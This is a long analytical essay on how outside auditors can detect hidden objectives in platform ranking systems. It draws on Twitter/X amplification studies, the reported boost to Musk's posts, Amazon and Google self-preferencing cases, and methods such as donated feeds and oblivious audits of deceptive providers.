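The best causal evidence on political amplification comes from Twitter. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, who worked for the company as employees or as a paid consultant, analysed a long-running experiment that had randomly assigned accounts to a chronological feed. This control group had nearly 2 million accounts active each day, according to the journal version (2022). Over the whole study, the researchers compared 46.5 million users who had the ranked feed with 11.6 million who did not, according to The Conversation. The ranked feed amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied, as *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) summarises the result.

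Because users were randomly assigned to feeds and both groups had the same supply of posts on the platform, differences between the groups cannot explain the tilt. The experiment is strong evidence that Twitter's personalised feed caused it, but doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. The ranked feed differed from the chronological one in its candidate pool, learned predictions and weights, and any of these could have favoured the right without a political boost. Learned predictions are a credible cause, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulated ranking produced a similar pattern from predicted reactions alone. Feedback also affected the control group, since its members read posts by people who were writing for an audience that mostly had ranked feeds.

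Learned predictions could also explain why right-leaning posts gained about equally among left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts in the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues. A model could have learned from millions of users that such posts draw replies from both supporters and opponents, and ranked them higher for everyone.

### What users react to and what they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranked feed showed users posts they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order.

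The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Overall, participants said they wanted to see posts like the ranked ones slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they said they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 standard deviations.

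If we measure merit by what users say they want, the quality of the posts can't explain which political posts Twitter chose. The results favour learned behaviour as the explanation, since Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But a deliberate bonus for angry posts could have produced the same ratings. The candidate pool may have contributed too, because only the ranked feed included strangers' posts. Milli and colleagues also acknowledge that past ranking had influenced whom participants followed and what people chose to write. The chronological feed was therefore partly a product of the ranking system.

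Milli and colleagues also re-ordered each participant's 20 or so posts by stated preference and kept the top ten. This list contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. A rule that gives people what they ask for can therefore produce a political tilt even if it has no political term.

### Accounts close to the owner

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to find which accounts gained from the ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account in each feed. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts lost it. In the full sample, the same was true in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and Independents.

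The researchers then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to explain these changes. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more conflict-stirring content or if Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had replied to or retweeted them. The accounts Musk had engaged with reached 1.5 more participants on average than similar accounts he had not. With these factors controlled, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably benefited from behaving in ways the algorithm rewarded, and not necessarily from their politics.

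This favours learned behaviour, and perhaps outside optimisation, but it doesn't rule out a political objective. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility relative to neutral ones after all the controls, so part of the gap between left and right remained. The control for Musk's attention may also remove some of the effect being measured. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice the 48 expected by chance. If Twitter was favouring accounts close to its owner, that would be a hidden objective with a political tilt. Controlling for closeness would hide it, just as comparing only flights with the same kind of connection would have hidden the preference in SABRE.

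The ranked feed could also have influenced Musk's replies by showing him certain accounts. Musk's account reached 179 participants in the ranked feed and 94 in the chronological one. A boost for his posts could explain the difference, but so could unusually high engagement with them. Efstratiou and colleagues caution that their findings are not necessarily causal.

### A formula that rewards quick reactions

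Li and Gao studied a different tilt on X, towards posts that link to unreliable websites. They rated the credibility of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election by the sites the posts linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of all replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46.4 per cent on high-credibility ones. X's formula adds up the predicted reactions, so many expected likes and retweets can make up for few expected replies.

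In their simulation, Li and Gao replaced the plain sum with a "gate" that cut a post's score if the model predicted few replies and quotes. The gate reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 2.9 to 8.2 per cent, depending on how strict it was. Changing the weights was much less effective, and 74.3 per cent of the sets of weights they tried shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts.

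These results favour the explanation that the tilt is a side effect of the scoring formula combined with what the model learns about users' reactions. It could have arisen without anyone at X wanting unreliable posts to rank higher. But the advantage is only relative to the gated formula. In the real data, low-credibility posts received about a third as many impressions on average as high-credibility ones.

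The simulation shows that the formula could produce such a tilt, but not that it accounts for the tilt on X. Li and Gao's model used 18 features, compared with several thousand in X's. It contained no hidden boost for any source, so the simulation could not have detected one.

### Matched items

To separate the effect of an author's party on ranking from the effect of replies, an auditor could publish the same post from matched accounts that differ only in their declared party. But readers also see the party and may reply differently because of it, and the ranking system will then respond to those replies.

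Pal and Susarla designed an experiment to avoid this problem in advertising, where a platform's software selects who sees each ad. They ran three versions of an ad on Meta. The second version's metadata included text aimed at women, which the software could read but users could not see.

| Version | Metadata | Text that users saw | Women's share of showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generic | Generic | 34.49% |
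| 2 | Aimed at women | Generic | 36.56% |
| 3 | Aimed at women | Aimed at women | 35.86% |

Users saw identical ads in versions 1 and 2, so any systematic difference between those versions must come from the software's response to the metadata. The difference between versions 2 and 3 measures the effect of the visible text. Pal and Susarla estimate the first effect at +2.07 percentage points and the second at −0.68. A conventional test with only versions 1 and 3 would have combined the two effects into +1.39. Adding the audience's gender to the regression would not have separated them, because the ad changed who saw it.

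Both effects could easily be due to chance. The 2.07-point effect has a standard error of 1.84 and a p-value of 0.48 after correction for multiple tests. Each version had about 34,000 showings, but treating them as independent would have made the standard error roughly five times too small. By the usual formula, a shift would have to be about 5 points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Pal and Susarla's statement that three-quarters of the shift was algorithmic is therefore only a suggestion.

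A larger experiment of this kind could show that the software responds to a feature, but not why. Meta's software might show an ad to more women because it predicts that they will click on it, or because someone has programmed it to favour women.

Akpinar and colleagues propose varying the user instead of the item. One of their measures is how high users can make their probability of seeing an item by changing a limited number of their own past ratings. An auditor with test accounts could estimate something similar for posts. If party P's posts stayed at the top whatever an account did, that account's history could not be the reason. Ruling out what the model has learned from everyone else would require retraining the system on different data, which outsiders cannot do.

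### Placebos and dated changes

A placebo feature resembles the suspected feature in every relevant way except the one under suspicion. If replies explain party P's advantage, sports commentators who draw as many replies should gain as much from the ranking. Suppose the ranked feed amplifies party P's posts by 20 per cent. If it amplifies the commentators' posts by 19 per cent, replies are probably the reason, but if it amplifies them by only 2 per cent, the auditor should look for something specific to the party or to politics.

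Li and Gao used a placebo to check their explanation. High-credibility posts had more predicted engagement overall, so any penalty for low engagement might have reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts. They therefore built a second gate that cut the scores of posts with few expected likes and retweets. This gate had a smaller effect than the original on low-credibility posts' exposure, and it tended to raise posts that relied on quick reactions, which the original had lowered.

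A change to the formula on a known date is another way to tell whether a party's advantage comes from the weight on replies or from a fixed boost for that party. Suppose party P's posts have a 20 per cent chance of a reply and other posts have a 10 per cent chance. With a reply weight of 13.5, party P gains an advantage of 1.35 points. With a weight of 5, the advantage falls to 0.5 points. If the advantage came from a fixed boost of 1.35 points instead, it would stay the same.

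However, the test may have little power. In Li and Gao's simulation, X's new weights had no detectable effect on the credibility gap and barely changed the order of posts. The platform may also change its prediction model or candidate pool at the same time, and it may not have begun using the new weights on the date it published them. Waldfogel's comparison of Amazon's brands with other well-known brands was more convincing because it combined a sudden change with a placebo group that did not change.

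### Testing rival models on new data

Two explanations that fit the old lists equally well may make different predictions about new ones. The auditor can fit a reply rule and a boost rule to one set of lists, then use each to predict which of two posts ranks higher in lists that were not used for fitting. Suppose the rules agree on 950 of 1,000 new pairs and predict 855 of those correctly. Of the 50 pairs on which they disagree, the reply rule predicts 40 correctly and the boost rule 10. Their overall accuracies, 89.5 and 86.5 per cent, are close, even though the reply rule was correct on four out of five of the pairs that the rules ranked differently. An auditor should therefore seek out pairs on which the rules disagree.

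Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, tried to identify a recommender from users' behaviour without seeing its recommendations. For each candidate recommender, they simulated what it would have shown people and trained a model to predict what those people would do next. They then selected the candidate whose model best predicted new behaviour.

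Because suitable social media data are rare, Guidotti and colleagues tested the method on simulated links between authors in a database of over 5 million academic papers. In the test they report in detail, the true recommender was LightGCN, a standard method based on networks of users and items. The model that assumed LightGCN had a prediction loss of 0.090 (lower is better), compared with 0.145 for the next best model and 0.428 for a model that assumed no recommender.

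This is encouraging evidence that behaviour can reveal the presence of a recommender. The choice between the top two is less certain, because their losses varied across the five test splits by more than the gap between them. The method also always picks the best candidate on its list, even if the true recommender isn't on it. To look for a party boost, an auditor would have to compare two candidates identical except for the boost, a much finer distinction than the ones Guidotti and colleagues tested.

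### Tracing responsibility through the stages

An auditor who can rerun the system can test its parts directly, most obviously by switching off one part at a time and seeing whether the list changes. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method misses most of the causes when several parts can produce the same result.

One of their examples comes from a film recommender that they built with nine methods of finding candidates. It ranked *Mary Poppins* fifteenth for one user, outside the displayed top ten. One of the methods had not suggested the film, and switching off that method alone made no difference. Switching off three particular others also left the film out of the top ten, but switching off all four moved it to sixth. The first method had been supporting competing films that took up places on the shortlist.

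Li and colleagues call a part responsible if it becomes decisive after some set of other changes that leave the result as it was. The degree of responsibility is

responsibility = 1 / (1 + number of other changes needed)

The method in the example therefore has a responsibility of 1/4. Across 258,809 cases from three datasets, switching off one part at a time found only 0.36 to 7.45 per cent of the responsible parts. If a platform switches off a suspected boost and the list stays the same, the boost may still have played a role, because another rule could have been producing the same effect.

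The definition is broad, and it depends on which changes the auditor allows. Every displayed film has at least one responsible part, since switching off all nine methods would eventually remove it. Of the films left out, 90 to 98 per cent stayed out under every permitted combination, so something outside the tested parts must have excluded them. The full procedure reruns the system 512 or 1,024 times for each request, and the number doubles with every part added. This was feasible on a small reconstructed recommender, but a regulator would need the platform's cooperation or a legal order to try it on a real one.

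### Intent

Even a complete rerun cannot show why an operator chose a rule. One operator might give replies a high weight because they keep people on the site, and another because it knows this favors party P, whose posts draw more replies. If both run the same code on the same data, they will produce the same lists and experimental results.

Labels in the code are also ambiguous. The code that Twitter published in March 2023 could mark users as Democrats or Republicans and identify posts by Musk. Efstratiou and colleagues think these flags were probably there for testing and monitoring. The flags are evidence that engineers could measure how a change affected each party, but not that anyone used party to rank posts.

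What an operator knew, and when, is better evidence. Twitter publicised Huszár and colleagues' findings in 2021, so by then it knew that its feed favoured the right in most of the countries studied. It could have kept the ranking because it wanted that result, cared more about engagement, or had no better alternative.

Records of rejected alternatives could help distinguish these motives. If engineers had tested a version that removed the tilt without reducing engagement, and managers had rejected it, engagement would no longer be a good explanation for keeping the old one. Li and Gao's gate may be such a version for low-credibility posts, since it did not reduce expected engagement in their simulation. Only X could test whether that holds for real users, and its response to the result would appear only in its internal records.

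## Have outside audits found ranking rules that were later confirmed?

Leaks, lawsuits, code releases or regulators' decisions sometimes make internal records public. We can then compare what outsiders had inferred about a ranking rule with what the operator was doing. Roth and colleagues' study of LinkedIn allowed such a comparison. The outcome test gave the right direction but did not identify the cause.

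### Elon Musk's posts in February 2023

During the Super Bowl on 12 February 2023, Elon Musk and President Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles, and Biden's post drew far more views. Two days later the newsletter Platformer, citing people inside Twitter, reported that Musk had put about 80 engineers on the problem and that they had multiplied his posts' score by 1,000. Musk called the reports false, but Graham and Andrejevic (2024) recount that he also posted a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", forcing a bottle on another, labelled "Twitter". The inside evidence consists of anonymous staff accounts, a joke that seems to confirm them, and Musk's denial. Most audits get less inside evidence than this, though it doesn't include a document.

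Outsiders could check the story against public view counts. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) compared views on Musk's posts with a baseline from the first week of February. From 13 to 16 February, the running average rose to four standard deviations above that baseline. Biden's posts, which served as a placebo, had occasional outliers but no such rise. The share of viewers who liked a post did not change for either man.

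Gravino and colleagues rule out unusual engagement as the reason Musk's posts spread, because viewers would then have liked them more often. This conclusion is probably right but a little too strong, since an engaging post can end up with an ordinary like rate if it spreads to less interested users.

A technical repair is a more serious rival explanation. On 12 February Musk said that engineers had fixed a fault that kept up to 95 per cent of his posts out of his followers' chronological feeds, and another that penalised large accounts for the number of people blocking them. Either repair could have raised his views without any special treatment. However, a temporary boost fits the evidence better, because a repair should have raised his views permanently. The anomaly lasted four days, and the number of new people quoting Musk's posts also jumped and then returned to its earlier trend.

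The boost's size is much harder to infer from the outside data. The figure of four standard deviations measures how unusual the views were and can't be converted into a factor in the score. Efstratiou and colleagues' data from the same month show that Musk's account reached 1.9 times as many participants in the ranked feed as in the chronological one, which is compatible with a factor of 1,000. But if the best post in a feed scores 2 and Musk's scores 0.02, any factor above 100 puts his post first, so factors of 200 and 1,000 would produce the same list.

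This was also an easy test, because the researchers knew which account to look at and when. Users had noticed Musk's tweets filling their feeds by 14 February, before anyone had published an analysis. The code that Twitter released at the end of March could not show whether the rule had existed in February. Li and Gao point out that a platform can easily change the step that combines predicted reactions into a score, so the rule could have been removed by then.

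### A multiplier for subscribers

The March 2023 code did reveal a different preference, for paying accounts. It multiplied the score of a paying account's post by 4 if the user followed that account, and by 2 if not. Twitter had already advertised better placement in replies and searches as a benefit of its subscription, so the general idea was public, but the size of the advantage in the main feed was new.

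Multiplying a score by 4 adds 1.39 to its natural logarithm, and multiplying by 2 adds 0.69. If the logarithms of the scores in a user's candidate pool were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the multiplier of 4 would lift a post from the 50th percentile to the 92nd, and the multiplier of 2 would lift it to the 76th. If the standard deviation were 2, they would lift it only to the 76th and 64th percentiles.

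Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 release by default multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If the same factor applied in 2023, a post from a paying account the user did not follow would have received 2 × 0.75, or 1.5, times its original score. It would have ranked above a post with the same original score from a followed account that did not pay.

These numbers were defaults, and Twitter's live system could have used other values. The code is therefore strong evidence that Twitter had built a rule favouring subscribers, but weaker evidence of how much the rule affected rankings on any given day.

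An auditor who compared subscribers with other users would have found that subscribers got more reach, but might have misjudged how much of the difference came from the ranking rule. People who pay for reach probably post more and try harder to provoke replies, which would raise their scores anyway. Comparing the same accounts before and after they subscribed would help, unless they also started trying harder when they subscribed. Twitter accidentally created a cleaner comparison in April 2023, when it gave the subscriber's badge to some celebrities who had not paid for it. If the ranking rule depended on the badge, any jump in their reach could not have come from a decision to pay.

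### A break in July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement with Musk's posts on X before and after that date to engagement with other prominent political accounts, including Jack Posobiec and Tucker Carlson on the right and Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris on the left. Their data covered more than 56,000 posts from January to 25 October 2024, according to The Independent.

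| Measure | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 1.52 times |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.24 times |

Each figure in the last column is one growth factor divided by the other, for instance 2.38 divided by 1.57. Graham and Andrejevic write that Musk's advantage was largest in retweets and likes, but in relative terms it was largest in views. This fits their suspicion of a ranking boost better, because a boost acts directly on views. Likes per view rose by about 20 per cent for Musk and 46 per cent for the others, so his additional viewers seem to have been less interested than theirs. By the logic of an outcome test, a boost would produce this pattern, but so would the endorsement if it drew many curious people who had never cared for his posts. The calculation is rough because it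 uses averages over different accounts.

The main difficulty is the date. The assassination attempt on Trump and Musk's endorsement of him both gave people good reasons to read Musk's posts. An audit that looks for a sudden change over time can't separate those effects from the effect of a code change on the same day. Someone else who had just endorsed Trump would be a better comparison than politicians who had been campaigning all year. The investor Bill Ackman, for example, also endorsed Trump on X on 13 July. If Ackman's view counts had grown as much as Musk's, the endorsement would be enough to explain the increase.

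The abstract of Graham and Andrejevic's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, describes a shift that affected "all accounts under examination" and suggests changes to the platform as a whole. Graham and Andrejevic also found that Republican-leaning accounts gained more visibility than Democratic ones after July. They acknowledge that X's restrictions limited how much data they could collect, and that nobody can be sure of the cause without access to the company's systems. X did not reply to a request for comment.

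The July 2024 break lacks the kind of inside evidence that supported the 2023 story. Graham has since cited the break alongside newer experiments on X's feed, but those experiments test how a feed affects its readers, not whether X boosted Musk's posts in 2024. Morosini and colleagues' audit found that X's ranked feed contained more right-leaning posts that November, but this doesn't show that X boosted Musk's posts. X's later code releases describe later systems. It is still reasonable to suspect that X boosted his posts, partly because of what Musk reportedly did in 2023.

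### Investigations of X in France and the European Union

Criminal investigators can demand records that researchers cannot. Paris prosecutors began looking into X's algorithms in January 2025, after a member of parliament complained that changes to them had distorted what users saw. Police took over the investigation that July. X denied manipulating its algorithm and refused to hand it over, calling the case political. In February 2026 investigators searched the company's Paris offices.

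The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and asked for internal documents about its recommender in January 2025. Its first fine, €120 million in December 2025, concerned the paid blue badge, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, not how X ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its inquiry into the recommender and opened the investigation of X's language model Grok that Bekavac and Mayer mention.

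As of early 2026, neither authority had published a finding that X favoured a person or a party. The European inquiry might never produce one, because it concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks its recommender creates. X could have failed to do this without having a hidden objective. The French case is more relevant to hidden objectives, since prosecutors have to consider whether someone deliberately interfered with the system.

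### Amazon's documents and the American lawsuit

In October 2021 Reuters reported on internal Amazon documents from India. The documents described a technique called "search seeding", which the company's private-brands team had used to get newly launched products into the first two or three search results. They also described "search sparkles", which placed banners for Amazon's products above the results. Amazon said that it had not seen the documents, that the claims were incorrect, and that it ranked results by relevance regardless of who owned the brand.

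The Markup ran its searches in the United States that January and published the results a day after Reuters. Both reports indicate that Amazon favored its own products, and they agree on where it placed them. The Markup found them concentrated in the first place on the page, where seeding would put them. Neither report shows that a general term in the score lifted every Amazon product. If a rule reserved a few places for Amazon's products, a rank regression would spread the effect over all of them and give an average gain of several places, which hardly any product actually received.

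The match is limited because the documents date back to 2016 and cover one country. They make it more plausible that Amazon used a special rule in the United States, but they don't show whether Farronato and colleagues' estimate was the right size. They also don't contradict Jürgensmeier and Skiera, who found no preference in Europe, because a boost that applied only at launch would barely show in a comparison of established products.

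The US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. Among other things, the FTC alleges that Amazon biases its search results towards its own products over products it knows are better. Amazon denies this. In 2024 the court allowed the federal case to proceed and scheduled the trial for February 2027. The FTC has read Amazon's files, but no court has yet tested its allegation.

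The word "knows" goes beyond anything outsiders have measured. Farronato and colleagues could not rule out the possibility that Amazon's brands deserved their places. Internal experiments showing that shoppers bought less when Amazon's products moved up would rule it out, and would also be evidence of intent.

### Google Shopping: a visible box and hidden demotions

Price comparison sites complained about Google for years before regulators acted. Foundem, a small British site, said that Google had pushed it far down the results in 2006 while Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine kept ranking it well. Rival search engines were a sensible baseline for how high the site deserved to rank, but a single site's fall could still have had many causes, including a legitimate judgement that people would rather see shops than another page of links.

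The European Commission opened its investigation of Google in November 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017. Its summary of the decision, *Antitrust* (2017), describes two practices. Google placed its own comparison service at or near the top of the page whenever that service had results. It also used criteria in its general ranking algorithms that demoted rival comparison services. Google's own service was not subject to those algorithms.

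Anyone could see the first practice because the box was on the screen, but outsiders could see only the results of the second. Scraping could have shown that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four, but showing that ranking criteria had put it there required access to Google's internal information. The European Commission used internal documents, traffic records and about 1.7 billion real search queries. In one of those documents, from 2006, Google staff wrote that the company's shopping service, then named Froogle, "simply doesn't work", which undermines the defence that the service rose on merit.

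The European Commission also had to show that a result's position affected how many clicks it got. On desktop computers, about 95 per cent of clicks on ordinary results went to the first page, 35 per cent to the top result, and 1 per cent to the first result on page two. These shares also reflect the quality of the results, so the Commission added evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

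The timing of changes in traffic was further evidence. After the demotions, traffic to certain rivals suddenly fell by 85 per cent in Britain, by up to 92 per cent in Germany and by 80 per cent in France, and the Commission could not explain the drops by other factors. Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in Britain after the conduct began, but this is weaker evidence than the drops because the growth built up over years in which online shopping also grew.

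Critics disputed what the decision had proved. Chilling Competition (2017), a competition-law blog, argued on the day of the decision that the case was about how Google displayed product results and advertisements, not about skewed ordinary results. But the decision's first article, as quoted in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Preliminary Issue)* (2025), covers both, condemning Google for "positioning and displaying more favourably" its own service. Project DisCo's *The Google Shopping Decision*, from an industry association whose members include Google, made the better point that nobody had shown a deliberate demotion of individual competitors, only general criteria that happened to lower comparison sites as a group.

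That is consistent with the Commission's own account. It also means that complainants were right that Google had demoted them, but the belief some held that it had singled them out by name was wrong, or at least unconfirmed. The choice of ranking criteria was enough to demote them, as it had been with SABRE.

A rank regression might have missed Google's favouring of its own service, because that service did not compete in the ordinary list and so had no rank there for a marker to explain. Controlling for features such as original content could also have hidden the demotion of rivals.

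The General Court largely upheld the decision against Google in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's further appeal in September 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining self-preferencing*). Whether Google's remedy worked is a separate dispute. In June 2026, the company told a tribunal that it had ended the abuse, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*.

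### The 2026 decision on Google Search

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google another €460 million, this time under the Digital Markets Act. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google displayed its own services at the top of the page or with richer pictures and filters, and did not give similar services from other companies the same prominence. The €890 million total includes a separate fine over Google's app store.

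The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games. To find a breach, the Commission asked in each case whether Google offers a service distinct from search and shows it among the results, whether other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and whether Google treats its own service more favourably.

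Most of the argument concerned the first question. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, gives the example of a user who searches for "play solitaire" and gets a game on the results page. The Commission treated these games as a separate service because Google writes them itself instead of finding them on the web. It treated sports results the same way because Google fills them mostly with data licensed from a chosen group of suppliers. Google had argued in its compliance reports that units such as its local listings were previews of search results and not products of its own.

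Hardly any of this favouring was hidden. Every user could see the boxes, and an auditor could have measured their height, position and pictures from a screenshot. Internal access helped with questions such as where the sports data came from. The Act also requires no proof that the conduct affected competition, so the Commission did not have to repeat its earlier work on clicks and lost traffic. The decision confirms the visible favouring and classifies it legally. It did not uncover a secret term in a ranking score, so it is weak evidence of how well methods for detecting hidden objectives work.

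Google defended its search features on their merits. Walker, in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, said that compliance meant removing features that Europeans love, such as instant prices for hotels and flights, and blamed a small group of self-serving complainants. Google had already published supporting evidence in *Sharing data on our DMA hotels test* (Bethell, 2024), which reported that when Google removed hotel features from some European results, people took longer to find hotels, searched more and gave up more often.

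That experiment supports the claim that hotel features are useful, but it compared Google's box with no box. The dispute is over whether a rival's box in the same place, with the same pictures and filters, would serve people equally well. Google could test this with random placement, as in Haupt's procedure. When Google rolled out its changes to European search in September 2026, it again warned that they lowered quality. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning came from Google.

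Google was considering an appeal in July, according to PPC Land. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that the appeal Google announced on 29 September was against a different July order, on sharing data with other search engines and opening Android to rival AI services. The Commission described Google's proposed changes for shopping, hotels and flights as substantial progress towards compliance.

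### Suspicions that inside evidence did not support

The US Federal Trade Commission reviewed internal documents in its investigation of Google's search results. It closed that part of its inquiry in January 2013, concluding that Google had introduced its special boxes and ranking changes mainly to improve its results, even where they hurt competitors. The European Commission later condemned overlapping conduct under a different law. Both authorities largely agreed that Google put its boxes at the top, but they disagreed about whether a good reason for doing so was enough to justify it.

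Email spam filters offer a similar case, although they only sort messages into two groups. In *Left or Right*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) found that during the 2020 American election Gmail sent more campaign emails from the right than from the left to spam, while Outlook and Yahoo did the opposite. Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that Google was trying to help Democrats, a motive the audit had not attributed to it. The commission dismissed the complaint in 2023, accepting that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons.

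### Why the confirmed cases flatter the auditors

The number of successes above cannot be treated as a detection rate, because a hidden rule is known only if somebody exposes it. People are more likely to expose rules that are large, crude or aimed at someone famous, and outside methods also find those rules most easily.

Suppose 100 platforms each have one hidden ranking rule, and 20 of the rules are large and 80 small. Audits would detect 90 per cent of the large rules and 10 per cent of the small ones, or 26 in all. Leaks and lawsuits would expose 10 of the large rules and 4 of the small ones. Audits would detect an average of 9.4 of those 14, or 67 per cent. Anyone who judged audits only by the exposed rules would therefore put their detection rate at more than twice the true 26 per cent.

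The list of confirmed rules also includes no honest platforms, so we can't use it to estimate how often auditors raise false alarms. Operators rarely publish the code and records that would clear them, and a denial alone is weak evidence after the events of February 2023. A regulator with the power to inspect ranking systems could get a fairer sample by choosing platforms at random, whether or not anyone had complained. It could then ask outside auditors to commit to a verdict on each platform before it opened the files.

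## What do user panels, data requests and published code add?

An outside audit is useful only if the auditor sees what ordinary users see. A platform could show auditors different results from the ones it shows users, so auditors need a way to check whether the two match.

### Comparing with real users' lists

The most direct way to check whether test accounts get the same ranking as real users is to ask a panel of volunteers to share their feeds. Suppose an auditor's test accounts find that a ranked feed amplifies party P's posts by 5 per cent. The auditor then asks 500 volunteers to share both their ranked and their chronological feeds. If the amplification in their feeds is 6 per cent, the test accounts are probably getting much the same ranking as everyone else. If it is 40 per cent, the auditor shouldn't generalise from the test accounts. The difference may have an innocent cause, since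 test accounts lack the volunteers' years of history, so volunteers who joined recently make a fairer comparison. The panel is also biased, because people who agree to install tracking software are not typical users.

Donated lists can also expose errors in data that a platform hands over. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, recall that researchers found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with them. Suppose a platform supplies the stored feeds of 10,000 users, and n of those users have already given the auditor their own copies. If the platform's records are wrong for a share f of users, then

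chance that at least one copy fails to match = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a platform's records are wrong for 5 per cent of users, 50 donated copies have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one wrong record. If the records are wrong for 1 per cent of users, the chance is only about 40 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would take about 300 copies. These figures assume that the platform does not know who donated.

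### Knowing some of the right answers

An auditor without donated lists may still know what genuine answers should look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study this for classifiers that sort cases into two classes, such as loans to approve or refuse. Their auditor tests whether two groups of people get the favourable answer equally often, and has correct answers to the test questions from an independent source. A competent classifier should get most of these questions right, so too many errors suggest that its answers are not genuine.

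They prove that this check gives no protection if the platform knows what the auditor knows, for instance because the correct answers come from a public dataset. If the auditor keeps the answers private, it can calculate in advance the chance of detecting false answers. The chance depends on the number of questions and on the ratio of two distances: the distance from the correct answers to the nearest set of answers that would pass the fairness test, divided by the largest distance from the correct answers that the auditor will accept as honest error. If the ratio is 0.1, the chance is about 20 per cent with 100 questions, 74 per cent with 400 and 97 per cent with 900. (These figures come from the published formula with one sign reversed, because the original gives some probabilities above 1.) If the correct answers already treat the two groups equally, the ratio is zero and the check detects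 nothing.

The theorem assumes that all sets of answers within the accepted distance are equally likely to be the honest ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' experiments, which don't depend on this assumption, were less encouraging. They trained models to predict employment from American census data and to recognise features in photographs of celebrities, then raised the number of test questions from 100 to 5,000. With enough questions, the auditor could detect any hidden unfairness in a model that recognised smiles, but in the other three cases they report, some stayed undetectable even with 5,000 questions. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors.

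### Hiding which questions are tests

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, hide from the provider which of its answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of questions. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor then picks a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. Fetching an entry from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.1 seconds, which is fast enough for practical use.

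The auditor also includes a few check questions whose true answers it has obtained elsewhere, for example from the provider's ordinary public service. A single wrong answer to one of these exposes the provider. Godinot and colleagues estimated how often 50 check questions would catch a provider trying to conceal half of the gap between two groups:

| Task and groups compared | Provider knows the test questions | Test questions hidden |
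|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Predicting credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Detecting hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions helps because the provider would have to falsify answers throughout the large set. The rates in the last row stay low because the original gap was under one percentage point and one group was small, so very few false answers would conceal the gap. The improvement may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the theorem behind these figures gives a number of false answers that would be enough to pass the audit but doesn't prove that fewer would fail.

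Neither paper tests a ranking system. Unlike a classifier's answer about one loan applicant, a product's rank depends on everything else in the list, so an auditor of rankings should treat a whole list as one answer. For example, a shop could commit to its results for 20,000 searches, and the auditor could secretly retrieve 1,000 of them. Godinot and colleagues expect their method to extend to any measure for which one can limit the effect of a single false answer. Exposure is such a measure, because if the auditor averages the favoured group's share of exposure over 1,000 lists, one false list can change the average by at most a thousandth.

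Prior knowledge is less useful for checking rankings, because nobody has an independent record of the correct order of search results for kettles. Donated lists can replace correct answers if volunteers ran the same searches at about the same time. For a personalised feed, the platform would have to commit to stored copies of past feeds, since it can't recreate them later.

### Changing the list on the user's own screen

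A browser extension can also hide or re-order items in a platform's list before the user sees them. If researchers randomly assign users to different versions of the list, any systematic difference in behaviour between the groups must come from those changes. The researchers don't need the platform's cooperation, and they keep a record of the original order.

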